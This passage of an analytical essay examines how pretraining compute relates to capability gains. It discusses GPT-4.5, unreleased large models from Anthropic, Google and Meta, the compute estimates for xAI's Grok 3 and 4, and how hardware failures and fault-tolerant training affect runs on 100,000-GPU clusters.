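The average loss also doesn't show where the improvement occurs. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a variable name that appeared two lines earlier. If GPT-4.5 improved only on the hardest 2 percent of tokens, where a programmer has to make a real decision, the drop of 0.037 would mean that it gave the right choice about six times as much probability as before at each of those points. That could make it a much better programmer, while the same drop spread evenly over all tokens might be hard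 to notice.

Test scoring also makes gains uneven, because many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves 12 percent of these problems, and one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time solves 36 percent. On questions with a single step, the same improvement raises the score by only five points. This may partly explain why GPT-4.5 gained 27 points on AIME, which involves long calculations, and fewer than four on MMMLU. It can't be the whole explanation, because fixing software also takes many steps and the gain on SWE-bench Verified was small.

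Krajewski and colleagues found S-shaped curves that describe the same effect over a range of compute. Nobody outside OpenAI could fit such curves for GPT-4.5. Even a forecaster who knew its exact loss would not have known whether to expect 15 or 37 percent on AIME.

A model's benchmark scores depend on which text it was trained on as well as how much. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares models pretrained on different collections of text and finds that a crude statistic, the overlap between the words in the training text and the words in a benchmark, reliably predicts which model will score higher. Two models can therefore have the same loss on OpenAI's code but quite different scores on a science exam, because one was trained on more text that resembles the exam.

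Post-training makes the link looser still. Kaplan illustrated this by comparing OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the values:

| Model | Loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
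| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, but o1 and o3 scored higher still with base models no better at prediction than GPT-4o's. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but the first scored 130 and the second 140, a gain as large as that from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

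Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a floor under a model's abilities, not a ceiling. Even the floor depends on how the developer trains the model afterward. Loss can also understate a model's abilities. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

Ivanov also estimated how much models improve while their loss stays the same. He fitted his 19 models' scores on the capabilities index to their base models' loss and their release dates, which together explained 90 percent of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. If the same rate applied at OpenAI between May 2024 and February 2025, better post-training would have added about five points, and only the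 other half of GPT-4.5's ten-point lead over GPT-4o would have come from its lower loss. This is a loose estimate, because his models were all reasoning models and GPT-4.5 was not. But it suggests that pretraining produced only part of even the modest lead in OpenAI's launch table.

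## What became of the largest training runs at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI?

OpenAI sold GPT-4.5, but only for a while. Of the other four companies, only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sold its biggest models. Anthropic announced a large model but never released it, Google stopped updating the largest size of Gemini, and Meta previewed a model with nearly two trillion parameters but did not release it.

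Meta and xAI advertised the scale of their runs, so outsiders can roughly estimate their compute. Anthropic and Google said almost nothing about theirs, and most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources.

### Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic's Claude models came in three sizes, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, with Opus the largest. In June 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and promised to release 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Opus "later this year".

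The new Sonnet already made a large model harder to justify. It cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus and ran twice as fast. In Anthropic's own test of fixing and extending software, it solved 64 percent of the problems, compared with 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus. It also scored slightly higher on the MMLU exam questions, 88.7 percent against 86.8, according to Understanding AI. Anyone paying extra for 3.5 Opus would have expected it to beat the new Sonnet by a wide margin.

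In October, Anthropic released 3.5 Haiku and an improved version of 3.5 Sonnet, but no Opus. Around that time, Simon Willison and others noticed that Anthropic had removed mentions of the upcoming 3.5 Opus from parts of its website. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that marketing had decided to show only available, benchmarked models. Amodei said that Anthropic still planned to release the model but repeatedly declined to give a date. The next Opus it released was Claude Opus 4, in 2025.

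Bloomberg's explanation, in a November 2024 article that NDTV reprinted, was that the model had disappointed. Two people familiar with the matter said Anthropic had run into difficulties. One said the finished model did better on evaluations than the old Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and what it cost to build and run.

A month later, the research firm SemiAnalysis published nearly the opposite account. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws* that 3.5 Opus "performed well" and had scaled as it should. They said Anthropic kept the model in-house and used it to improve the October version of 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model, by generating training examples and helping to score Sonnet's answers so that training could reinforce the good ones. By their account, customers got a better Sonnet at about the same running cost, which left little reason to sell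 them an expensive Opus. They gave no test scores to back this up.

In January 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei appeared to deny that 3.5 Opus had been used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Sonnet was "not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive ...". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this to rule out training data from 3.5 Opus.

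But in the same passage Amodei dated Sonnet's training to nine to twelve months earlier, or roughly January to April 2024, which fits the version Anthropic launched in June. SemiAnalysis was writing about the October version, so Amodei and SemiAnalysis could both be right. Still, "in any way" is broad, and Anthropic sold both versions under the same name. If Amodei meant both versions, SemiAnalysis was wrong about what the larger model was used for.

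Amodei also wrote in the essay that AI companies sometimes use their spare chips to train larger models that are "not yet ready" or that take more than one try to get right. He was describing DeepSeek and the American companies in general, but his remark seems closer to Bloomberg's account than to SemiAnalysis's.

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* points out that the two accounts agree that Anthropic trained the model and then held it back, and suggests that both explanations could be true. It argues that customers would have paid a high price for a dramatically better model, since OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model.

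Bloomberg's source and SemiAnalysis may also have judged the model by different standards. Under the Chinchilla formula, a run can go exactly to plan and still reduce the total loss by only a few percent. One researcher could call that appropriate scaling because the loss matched the forecast, and another could be disappointed by the test scores given what the run cost.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a nickname for the October version of 3.5 Sonnet. He called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. The comparison with a mid-sized model made GPT-4.5 look like a poor use of compute, but if SemiAnalysis was right about 3.5 Opus, Sonnet may have owed part of its skill to a large pretraining run too.

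It is fairly certain that 3.5 Opus existed, because two accounts that disagree about its quality both say Anthropic finished training it. Amodei put the cost of training 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", but Anthropic has given no figure for 3.5 Opus, so outsiders can't tell whether it used ten times GPT-4's compute or much less.

### Google: the missing Ultra models

Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, with Ultra as the largest version. Two months later it announced the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it said performed at a "broadly similar level" to Ultra. The small 1.5 Flash followed in May 2024, but Google never released a 1.5 Ultra. In December 2024 it announced Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it said beat 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks. It later added a 2.0 Pro but no 2.0 Ultra.

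The gap in Google's product line is weak evidence about its training runs. Google may have trained an Ultra model and found it disappointing, or used it only to train smaller models, as SemiAnalysis said Anthropic did. It may also never have started training one, because its mid-sized models were improving quickly and cost less to run.

In Google's case, the press reports describe a model the company had trained. Three people told Bloomberg that an upcoming version of Gemini was not living up to internal expectations. The Information reported on the same day as Bloomberg that Google had struggled to improve Gemini at the previous year's rate, according to Understanding AI. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds that Google struggled despite using more training data and processing power, and that it expected to introduce the model in December. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company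 was "pleased with the progress".

The disappointing model probably belonged to Gemini 2.0, since Google introduced that generation in December. If so, Google marketed it under an ordinary name and didn't claim it was unusually large. But none of the reports identifies the model as an Ultra or gives its compute.

A model can also improve as much from pretraining as a scaling law predicts and still miss its developer's internal targets, because companies set those targets partly by looking at their competitors. In 2026, Google was again months late with a new Gemini Pro, this time because it fell short in coding, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Employees also complained of competing factions and of senior researchers leaving.

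### Meta: Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta gave far more detail. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Behemoth as a mixture-of-experts model with nearly 2 trillion total parameters, 288 billion of them active for any one token. Meta was training it on 32,000 GPUs, and the Llama 4 data mixture held more than 30 trillion tokens.

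With 30 trillion tokens, the rule of six gives

6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which is 2.4 times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI puts Behemoth at more than three times GPT-4. SemiAnalysis believed that the model needed several times as much text as the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model. Sixty trillion tokens would bring the total to about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, or 4.7 times GPT-4.

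Meta's hardware figures are consistent with this range. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, 32,000 GPUs would need 48 days to reach the low estimate and 96 days to reach the high one. Behemoth therefore probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several math and science benchmarks, but did not claim an overall lead. The comparison was among models answering without extended reasoning, and math was a weak area for GPT-4.5. Meta did not list Grok 3, which had scored higher than GPT-4.5 on the GPQA science questions, among the models Behemoth beat.

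Meta used Behemoth mainly to train smaller models through distillation. The smaller model learns from the actual next token and from the probabilities that the larger model gives to all the possible next tokens, which carry more information than the actual token alone. Meta trained Maverick this way and reported substantial improvements in quality.

### Why Meta held Behemoth back

In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, moving its internal target from April to June and then to "fall or later". According to RTÉ's summary, engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff wondered whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release. Capital Brief's summary adds that training problems had held back the model's performance. PYMNTS's *Meta Delays Rollout of Behemoth AI Model Amid Performance Concerns* also describes worries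 that the model would not live up to Meta's public statements about it. Meta had never publicly committed to a date, as Nusca (2025) noted in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*.

SemiAnalysis published the most detailed explanation, *Meta Superintelligence*, in July. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) listed what they believed were the main causes, beginning with how the model attended to earlier text.

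A language model uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the ones before it. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation this takes. To save memory, Meta used "chunked" attention, which divides the text into blocks of fixed size and relates each token only to earlier tokens in the same block, so the first token of a new block isn't connected to the one just before it. Some layers still covered the whole text, but SemiAnalysis thought there were too few of them. This would hurt a reasoning model most, because its chain of thought can run across many blocks. SemiAnalysis also believed that Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have revealed the problem.

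Meta also changed how the model assigned tokens to experts, the parts of the network that a mixture-of-experts model chooses between. Usually a router picks a few experts for each token, but some experts then receive many of the tokens while others get too little training. Meta began with "expert choice", in which the router picks a fixed number of tokens for each expert. This spreads the work evenly across the chips, but some tokens are processed by several experts and others by few or none.

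Expert choice also causes trouble once people start using the model. In SemiAnalysis's example of a training step, the experts choose from 128,000 tokens at once. When the model writes an answer, it produces only one token at a time for each user, so the experts have far fewer to choose from. Developers who start with expert choice commonly switch to the usual method before training ends, and Meta switched partway through training Behemoth. SemiAnalysis says this left Behemoth clearly worse than a model trained the usual way throughout.

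Meta also switched its source of training text during the run, from public collections to pages gathered by its own web crawler, and the team struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates. Finally, management was a problem because groups wanted to take the research in different directions, nobody with enough authority chose between them, and some design decisions went into the large run without proper small-scale tests.

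SemiAnalysis presented all this as its own belief, and it can't show how much damage each mistake did. But the explanation fits earlier reports of training problems and is more specific than anything that leaked about Google or Anthropic.

The New York Times reported that same month that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of weak internal results. Testing stopped after Meta set up a new Superintelligence Lab, whose leaders were discussing a closed model instead, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. A Meta spokesperson said the company would continue to release leading open models but added, "We haven’t released everything we’ve developed historically."

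Meta released its next new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. *Life After Llama* describes it as the company's first in a year and a closed alternative to the Llama models. According to Fortune (2026), it seemed to put Meta back in the race after many people had dismissed Llama 4 as a dud. Behemoth's only public legacy was therefore Scout and Maverick, which SemiAnalysis did not consider the best models of their size.

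### xAI: Grok 3

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a little over a week before GPT-4.5. It had trained the model on Colossus, its cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) claims "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" without naming the models or giving a total.

The claim is plausible. If xAI ran 100,000 H100 chips for three months at 33 percent of their peak speed, the rate used in the estimates for GPT-4, the run would have taken about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 12 times the figure for GPT-4 and close to the best estimate for GPT-4.5.

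Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 therefore come closest to being a pair of tenfold runs by different companies. The table compares the scores each company reported for its model without extended reasoning.

| Test | Grok 3 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 52.2% | 36.7% | 9.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 75.4% | 71.4% | 53.6% |
| MMMU (text and images) | 73.2% | 74.4% | 69.1% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 43.6% | 62.5% | 38.2% |

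Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were both well ahead of GPT-4o in math and science. But Grok 3 was only slightly better than GPT-4o on factual knowledge, which was GPT-4.5's clearest gain, so more pretraining compute doesn't automatically improve a model's recall of facts. One possible reason is that xAI used more of its compute to train on text and less to add parameters, which would leave less room for rare facts. Grok 4, released that July, cost $15 per million output tokens, a tenth of GPT-4.5's price. This also suggests that xAI used fewer parameters, although it may have been willing to accept smaller profits.

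The math scores are a poor guide to pretraining. In xAI's table, DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2 percent on AIME, slightly more than GPT-4.5. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had estimated that training the model cost about $6 million.

An early version of Grok 3 ranked first on Arena with a score of 1402. Karpathy tried the reasoning version for about two hours and placed it around the level of OpenAI's strongest models. He found this "quite incredible" because xAI had started from scratch only about a year earlier. *Grok 3 Scales Up* cited the model's performance as an argument for both massive pretraining and more computation while answering.

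xAI's own results show how much that second ingredient mattered. Grok 3 mini, a smaller model, scored 95.8 percent on AIME 2024 when xAI let it reason at length. The full-sized Grok 3 had scored 52.2 percent without reasoning.

### How xAI divided Grok 4's compute

Much of the extra compute for Grok 4, which is often cited as the largest training run of its time, went into reinforcement learning. At the launch in July 2025, xAI said it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining (TBPN Digest, *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores*, 2025). It also said it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3 (Palazzolo, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*). xAI's launch presentation showed Grok 3 and Grok 4 with equal amounts of pretraining.

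If pretraining each model took 1 unit of compute, reinforcement learning added 0.1 units for Grok 3 and 1 unit for Grok 4, so Grok 4's total was only about 1.8 times Grok 3's. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports an increase of more than an order of magnitude over the previous version, but that fits only the reinforcement learning.

"Equal compute" could also mean equal time on the chips, which is what a company pays for. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts one token at a time, which leaves more of each chip's capacity idle than pretraining does. In an analysis of training spending, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, chips perform half as many operations in an hour of reinforcement learning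 as in an hour of pretraining. If Grok 4's chip time was split equally between the two, pretraining would account for two-thirds of its FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, or 23 times as much as GPT-4. Its estimate of the resources involved uses a figure of 246 million H100-hours, at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch AI based these numbers on xAI's public statements, which it warns were often vague.

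The two estimates are hard to reconcile. At an H100's usual peak of about 10^15 operations per second, 246 million hours would yield 5 × 10^26 FLOP only if the chips averaged 56 percent of that peak. At the midpoints above, with the hours split equally, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^26, or 8 times GPT-4. Less precise arithmetic, which an H100 can do about twice as fast, might explain the gap. Transformer doubts a claim that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP and notes that other estimates are closer to 10^26.

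When xAI launched Grok 4, it reported a best score of 44.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, compared with 26.9 percent for the runner-up. It also reported a perfect score on the 2025 AIME. TBPN Digest took this as a sign that the questions had leaked into the training data, which is possible because they had been public since February. But Grok 3 had already scored 93.3 percent within days of the questions' release, when xAI gave it 64 attempts at each one and used the most common answer, so a perfect score five months later was not very surprising.

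Grok 4's lead didn't last, as OpenAI released GPT-5 the next month. Reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, both of which the newsletter Transformer describes as smaller. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

Grok 4 provides little evidence about the value of even larger pretraining runs, though. If xAI's presentation was accurate, Grok 4 used no more pretraining than Grok 3, so its improvement came from reinforcement learning, tool use and whatever else xAI changed.

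### Comparing the runs

| Model | Compute, relative to GPT-4 | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Unknown | Finished, never sold | Anonymous sources and SemiAnalysis, who disagree about its quality |
| Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Ultra | Unknown | Never released, perhaps never trained | A gap in the product line |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2.4 to 4.7 times | Finished with reported technical faults, never released | Meta's specifications and anonymous sources |
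| Grok 3 | About 12 times | Sold, briefly at or near the top | xAI's statements and public tests |
| Grok 4 | 8 to 23 times, including reinforcement learning | Sold, with a short-lived lead | xAI's statements and public tests |

Behemoth is the only one of these models with a detailed account of technical failure. It is a poor test of what ten times GPT-4's compute can do, because it probably used less than half that much. The mistakes SemiAnalysis describes could also have spoiled a smaller run, although that run would have been cheaper to repeat.

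Claude 3.5 Opus may have been a good model that made no commercial sense. Companies choose what to release partly based on results, so released models probably make large runs look better than they were, while leaks about unreleased models may make them look worse.

xAI's record is awkward for anyone who thinks scale had stopped working. A company less than two years old built one of the largest clusters in the world and used it to draw level with OpenAI and Google. It had no long lead in research, so compute must have done a good deal of the work.

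Grok 3's scale was not enough to put it clearly ahead. In March 2025 it shared first place on Arena with GPT-4.5, and competitors with much smaller training runs soon caught up. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

Better training methods may explain both facts. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei guessed that each year's improvements were equivalent to about four times as much compute, the same rate tmychow assumed. At that rate, about 20 months of improvements are equivalent to ten times as much compute. If xAI's methods were 20 months behind those of its best competitors, a model it trained with ten times their compute would have been only about as good as theirs.

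## What goes wrong when 100,000 chips train one model?

Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs, and OpenAI probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 for GPT-4.5. In a cluster that large, something breaks many times a day, and in an ordinary training run one broken part stops every chip. These faults made the largest runs slower and more expensive, but there is much less evidence that they made the finished models worse.

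### Why one fault stops every chip

Developers train a model in steps, and each step goes like this:

1. The cluster holds several copies of the model, each spread over a group of chips because it is too big for one chip's memory. Every group works through a different batch of text.
2. Each group calculates a gradient, which is a list of how much to raise or lower each parameter to make its text more probable.
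3. The groups send their gradients over the network and add them up.
4. Every group adjusts its copy by the same total, so all the copies stay identical.

In synchronous training, the groups of chips can't finish adding their gradients until the slowest group has sent its own. A step at Meta took about 20 seconds on average, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

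If one chip fails during a step, the others wait for numbers that never arrive. Eventually the software times out, and automatic tools or engineers replace the faulty server. All the chips then go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters and everything else needed to resume the run. They have to redo any work they did after that checkpoint.

A slow chip doesn't cause a restart, but every other chip has to wait for it at every step. Meta's engineers look for slow chips by measuring how long each one spends exchanging data. The slowest chip spends the least time on this, because it joins each exchange last and doesn't have to wait for the others. The engineers also built a tool for jobs that stop completely, which identifies the server the others are waiting for. They tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 97.8 percent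 of the time.

Salpekar and colleagues also counted what interrupted a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions. The GPUs' main memory alone caused 23 percent, while network switches and cables caused 5 percent and software bugs 7 percent. Some failures had unusual causes, such as a bug in the storage drives that stopped them from saving new data.

### The arithmetic of failure

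While training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, as *MoFa* (2025) notes. That is one about every 3.1 hours. The rate per GPU is

16,384 GPUs × 1,296 hours / 419 failures ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours per failure

so a single GPU, with its share of the surrounding equipment, caused trouble only about once in six years. But 100,000 GPUs get through 50,700 GPU-hours in half an hour. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of that size would therefore fail about every 30 minutes.

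How much this matters depends on how long a restart takes:

useful share of time = 1 − restart time / time between failures

| Time between failures | 3-minute restart | 10-minute restart | 15-minute restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (16,384 GPUs) | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| 30 minutes (100,000 GPUs at the same rate) | 90% | 67% | 50% |
| 18 minutes (Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs) | 83% | 44% | 17% |

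Restarts also take longer on a bigger cluster. Meta keeps a few spare GPUs ready because getting replacements from its internal cloud can take up to five minutes. The GPUs then have to reconnect to each other, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart can take several more minutes. In all, a restart at 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, even after Meta had worked hard to shorten it.

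Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. With 10 minutes for each restart, only 44 percent of the time is left for training, compared with 95 to 97 percent in their job on 32,000 GPUs. At these rates, 32,000 GPUs do the work of about 31,000 that never fail, and 100,000 do the work of 44,000, so tripling the cluster makes training only about 1.4 times as fast.

The 18-minute figure may be too pessimistic. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another. Their 32,000-GPU job had only 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, a 100,000-GPU job with the same rate would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. A 10-minute restart each time would still leave 80 percent of the time for training.

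But the 44 percent doesn't include the work the cluster has to repeat. Meta normally saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A synchronous run that failed every 18 minutes would often stop before saving any new work, so Meta would have to save much more frequently.

### Keeping the other chips working

To avoid these restarts, Meta's engineers built a system that divides the cluster into 10 to 20 large groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out for repairs and the others keep training, with a little less text in each step.

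The repaired group then has to catch up with a model that changes every 20 seconds. It copies the latest parameters from a healthy group while the healthy groups work on the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the total unchanged. It then uses the total from the others to make the same adjustment as they do, so all the copies match again.

Meta has tested how training handles the loss of a group of GPUs only once at full scale, in a short run on 98,000 GPUs in four buildings. The engineers split the GPUs into 12 groups and deliberately shut one down. Training stopped for about three minutes, then for about another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. A software bug and a system that prevents sudden changes in power use caused half of the three-minute stop. Salpekar and colleagues have since fixed the bug and found a way around the power problem,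 but they have not yet repeated the test.

They put the total stoppage at about three minutes per failure, which seems to assume that both fixes work. In every 18 minutes, the cluster would then train for 8 minutes with all its groups and for 7 minutes with 11 of the 12:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80 percent

With the measured stoppages, about 4.7 minutes in all, the same calculation gives 72 percent. Both figures are far better than 44 percent, but no one has yet shown that a run lasting months can reach them.

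Removing and re-adding groups during training could also harm the model, because the amount of text processed would vary from step to step. To test this, Meta trained much smaller models on 256 GPUs and repeatedly shut down up to three groups at once. The loss fluctuated for a while but ended up about the same as in an undisturbed run.

Meta also rewrote the software its GPUs use to exchange data. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that this shortened training steps for Llama 4 models by up to 12 percent and made starting a run up to 11 times faster on 96,000 GPUs. The faster start probably matters more on a cluster that has to restart dozens of times a day.

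Smaller clusters don't need such elaborate methods. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, kept 9,600 GPUs doing useful work on one job for 97 percent of a three-month period, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). For clusters well above 100,000 GPUs, the only evidence comes from simulations. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each group of GPUs some of the other groups' text, so that the remaining groups can fill in when one fails. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, this method cut training time by 40 to 50 percent compared with ordinary duplication of work. It still requires two to three times as much computation, so it would make sense only where failures are almost constant.

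### Errors that don't stop the run

A faulty chip can also produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because the groups add their gradients together, one wrong number can affect every copy of the model within a single step.

*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of the interruptions in its 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated such corruption occurred every week or two while it was training Gemini. At Llama 3's rate per chip, silent data corruption would interrupt a cluster of 100,000 GPUs about every day and a half.

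These errors are rare compared with ordinary breakdowns but much harder to trace. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, and engineers traced them all to seven servers. Each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers found the faulty server by working out which one held those parameters. They also wrote a test that trains on the same data several times with every source of variation switched off. A server that produces different results is probably faulty.

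These counts include only the errors someone noticed. Smaller errors could remain in a finished model, and no one knows how many do.

### Inside the GPT-4.5 run

In April 2025, Altman discussed GPT-4.5 with Alex Paino, Daniel Selsam and Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, the team had started the project about two years earlier, knowing that OpenAI would soon have a large new cluster. They prepared for about a year before starting the run. That puts the start of the run in spring 2024, which agrees with the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI began a large run in May.

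OpenAI spent part of that year on very large trial runs to find problems. The people designing the model and those building the computer systems began working closely together six to nine months before the launch. The project took hundreds of people, and one speaker described it as almost all of OpenAI's effort.

The team still launched the run with many problems unsolved. They said they almost always did this, because fixing everything first would have delayed the run too long. The new hardware broke down often at first, and much less once the engineers understood its faults. Training was also so much slower than planned that at one stage the projected finish was about two years away. Speed and morale both rose sharply after the team solved a few of the main problems. Some of the changes they made to the training during the run helped more than they had expected.

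OpenAI also couldn't get enough chips in one cluster, Tootoonchian said, so it had to train the model across several. This is harder because chips that are farther apart take longer to communicate. In Meta's network, the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times as long as between GPUs in the same rack. Meta therefore keeps each group of chips in one building, so that the groups exchange only gradients over the slower links.

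Estimates of GPT-4.5's compute that rely on satellite images of a single data center could be too low if some of OpenAI's clusters were at different sites. Today, a run of that size might fit at one site. The record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled about every seven months since xAI opened Colossus in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

### The explanation with the fewest votes

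One bug was especially hard to find. It crashed the run between once every hundred steps and once every thousand, rarely enough for people to dismiss the crashes as bad luck. The team also had several other open problems whose symptoms seemed unrelated. They voted on the most likely cause, and the correct explanation got the fewest votes.

The fault was in PyTorch, the open-source software that many developers use to train neural networks. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies the faulty routine as torch.sum, which adds up numbers. OpenAI had written most of the code for its heavy calculations itself and used PyTorch's only where speed hardly mattered. Its run happened to use a part of torch.sum that most programs never reach. An engineer found the faulty line by reading through the code, and fixing it solved all the open problems at once.

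Weights & Biases describes the bug as causing silent errors, while the team talked about crashes. A crash only delays training, but wrong sums could have damaged the model.

Even when there was no bug, the team often couldn't tell whether the run was healthy. They spent much of their time watching the loss curve, and about half of what worried them turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI won't have to solve all these problems again. Weights & Biases reports that the company could now retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. But Tootoonchian thought OpenAI would need a fault-tolerant system to scale up another tenfold, since GPT-4.5 was already at the edge of what its engineers could keep running. He wanted the network to recover from its own faults so that the training software wouldn't have to handle them. The team also expected any future run on 10 million GPUs to be only partly synchronous.

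### Did failures make the models worse?

Most of these failures couldn't have made GPT-4.5 a worse model. After a crash, the cluster goes back to a checkpoint and repeats the lost steps, so the final model should be about as good as without the crash.

Lost time could still hurt the model if a company cut its run short to meet a deadline. Suppose OpenAI had planned to use ten times GPT-4's compute but lost half of it to breakdowns. Under the Chinchilla formula with its published constants, the remaining fivefold increase would have cut the reducible loss by roughly 22 percent instead of 30. Even a run this disastrous would have kept about three-quarters of the expected gain.

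OpenAI's loss figures also make serious damage unlikely, since GPT-4.5's loss fell by roughly the predicted amount, as far as outsiders can tell.

Meta's record suggests that hardware failures didn't ruin Behemoth either. Salpekar and colleagues describe a job training a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters on 32,000 GPUs, and Behemoth matches all three details. If it was Behemoth, the cluster spent at least 95 percent of its time on useful training. Hardware failures would then be a poor explanation for the model's weak results, and the design mistakes that SemiAnalysis described would be a more likely one.

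Mistakes in the design or the data are more dangerous, because going back to a checkpoint doesn't remove them. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI found mid-run that its training text lacked variety. A team with a small model could have abandoned the run and started again the following week. The size of these runs probably did the most harm to the models by making ordinary mistakes too expensive to undo.

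Breakdowns raise the cost. A run that makes progress 80 percent of the time takes 20 percent more chip time than one that makes progress 96 percent of the time. For a run costing half a billion dollars, the Journal's figure for OpenAI, the extra time would cost about $100 million.

The delay also hurt GPT-4.5's reputation. If it had come out in mid-2024, when Microsoft had expected OpenAI's next big model, people would have compared it with GPT-4 or the first version of GPT-4o instead of the stronger models of February 2025. Faults caused only some of the delay. OpenAI also spent months on post-training.

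### Did OpenAI lose the ability to scale up?

In November 2025, SemiAnalysis's *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) claimed that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. The article, which praised the chips Google had used to train Gemini 3, presented this as a sign of how hard such runs are but gave no evidence for the claim.

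The claim depends on whether GPT-4.5's limited release counts as broad deployment. If it doesn't, the claim fits OpenAI's published loss figures, in which no model beat GPT-4.5 until 2026. But a gap in releases doesn't show whether OpenAI tried larger runs and failed or decided not to try.

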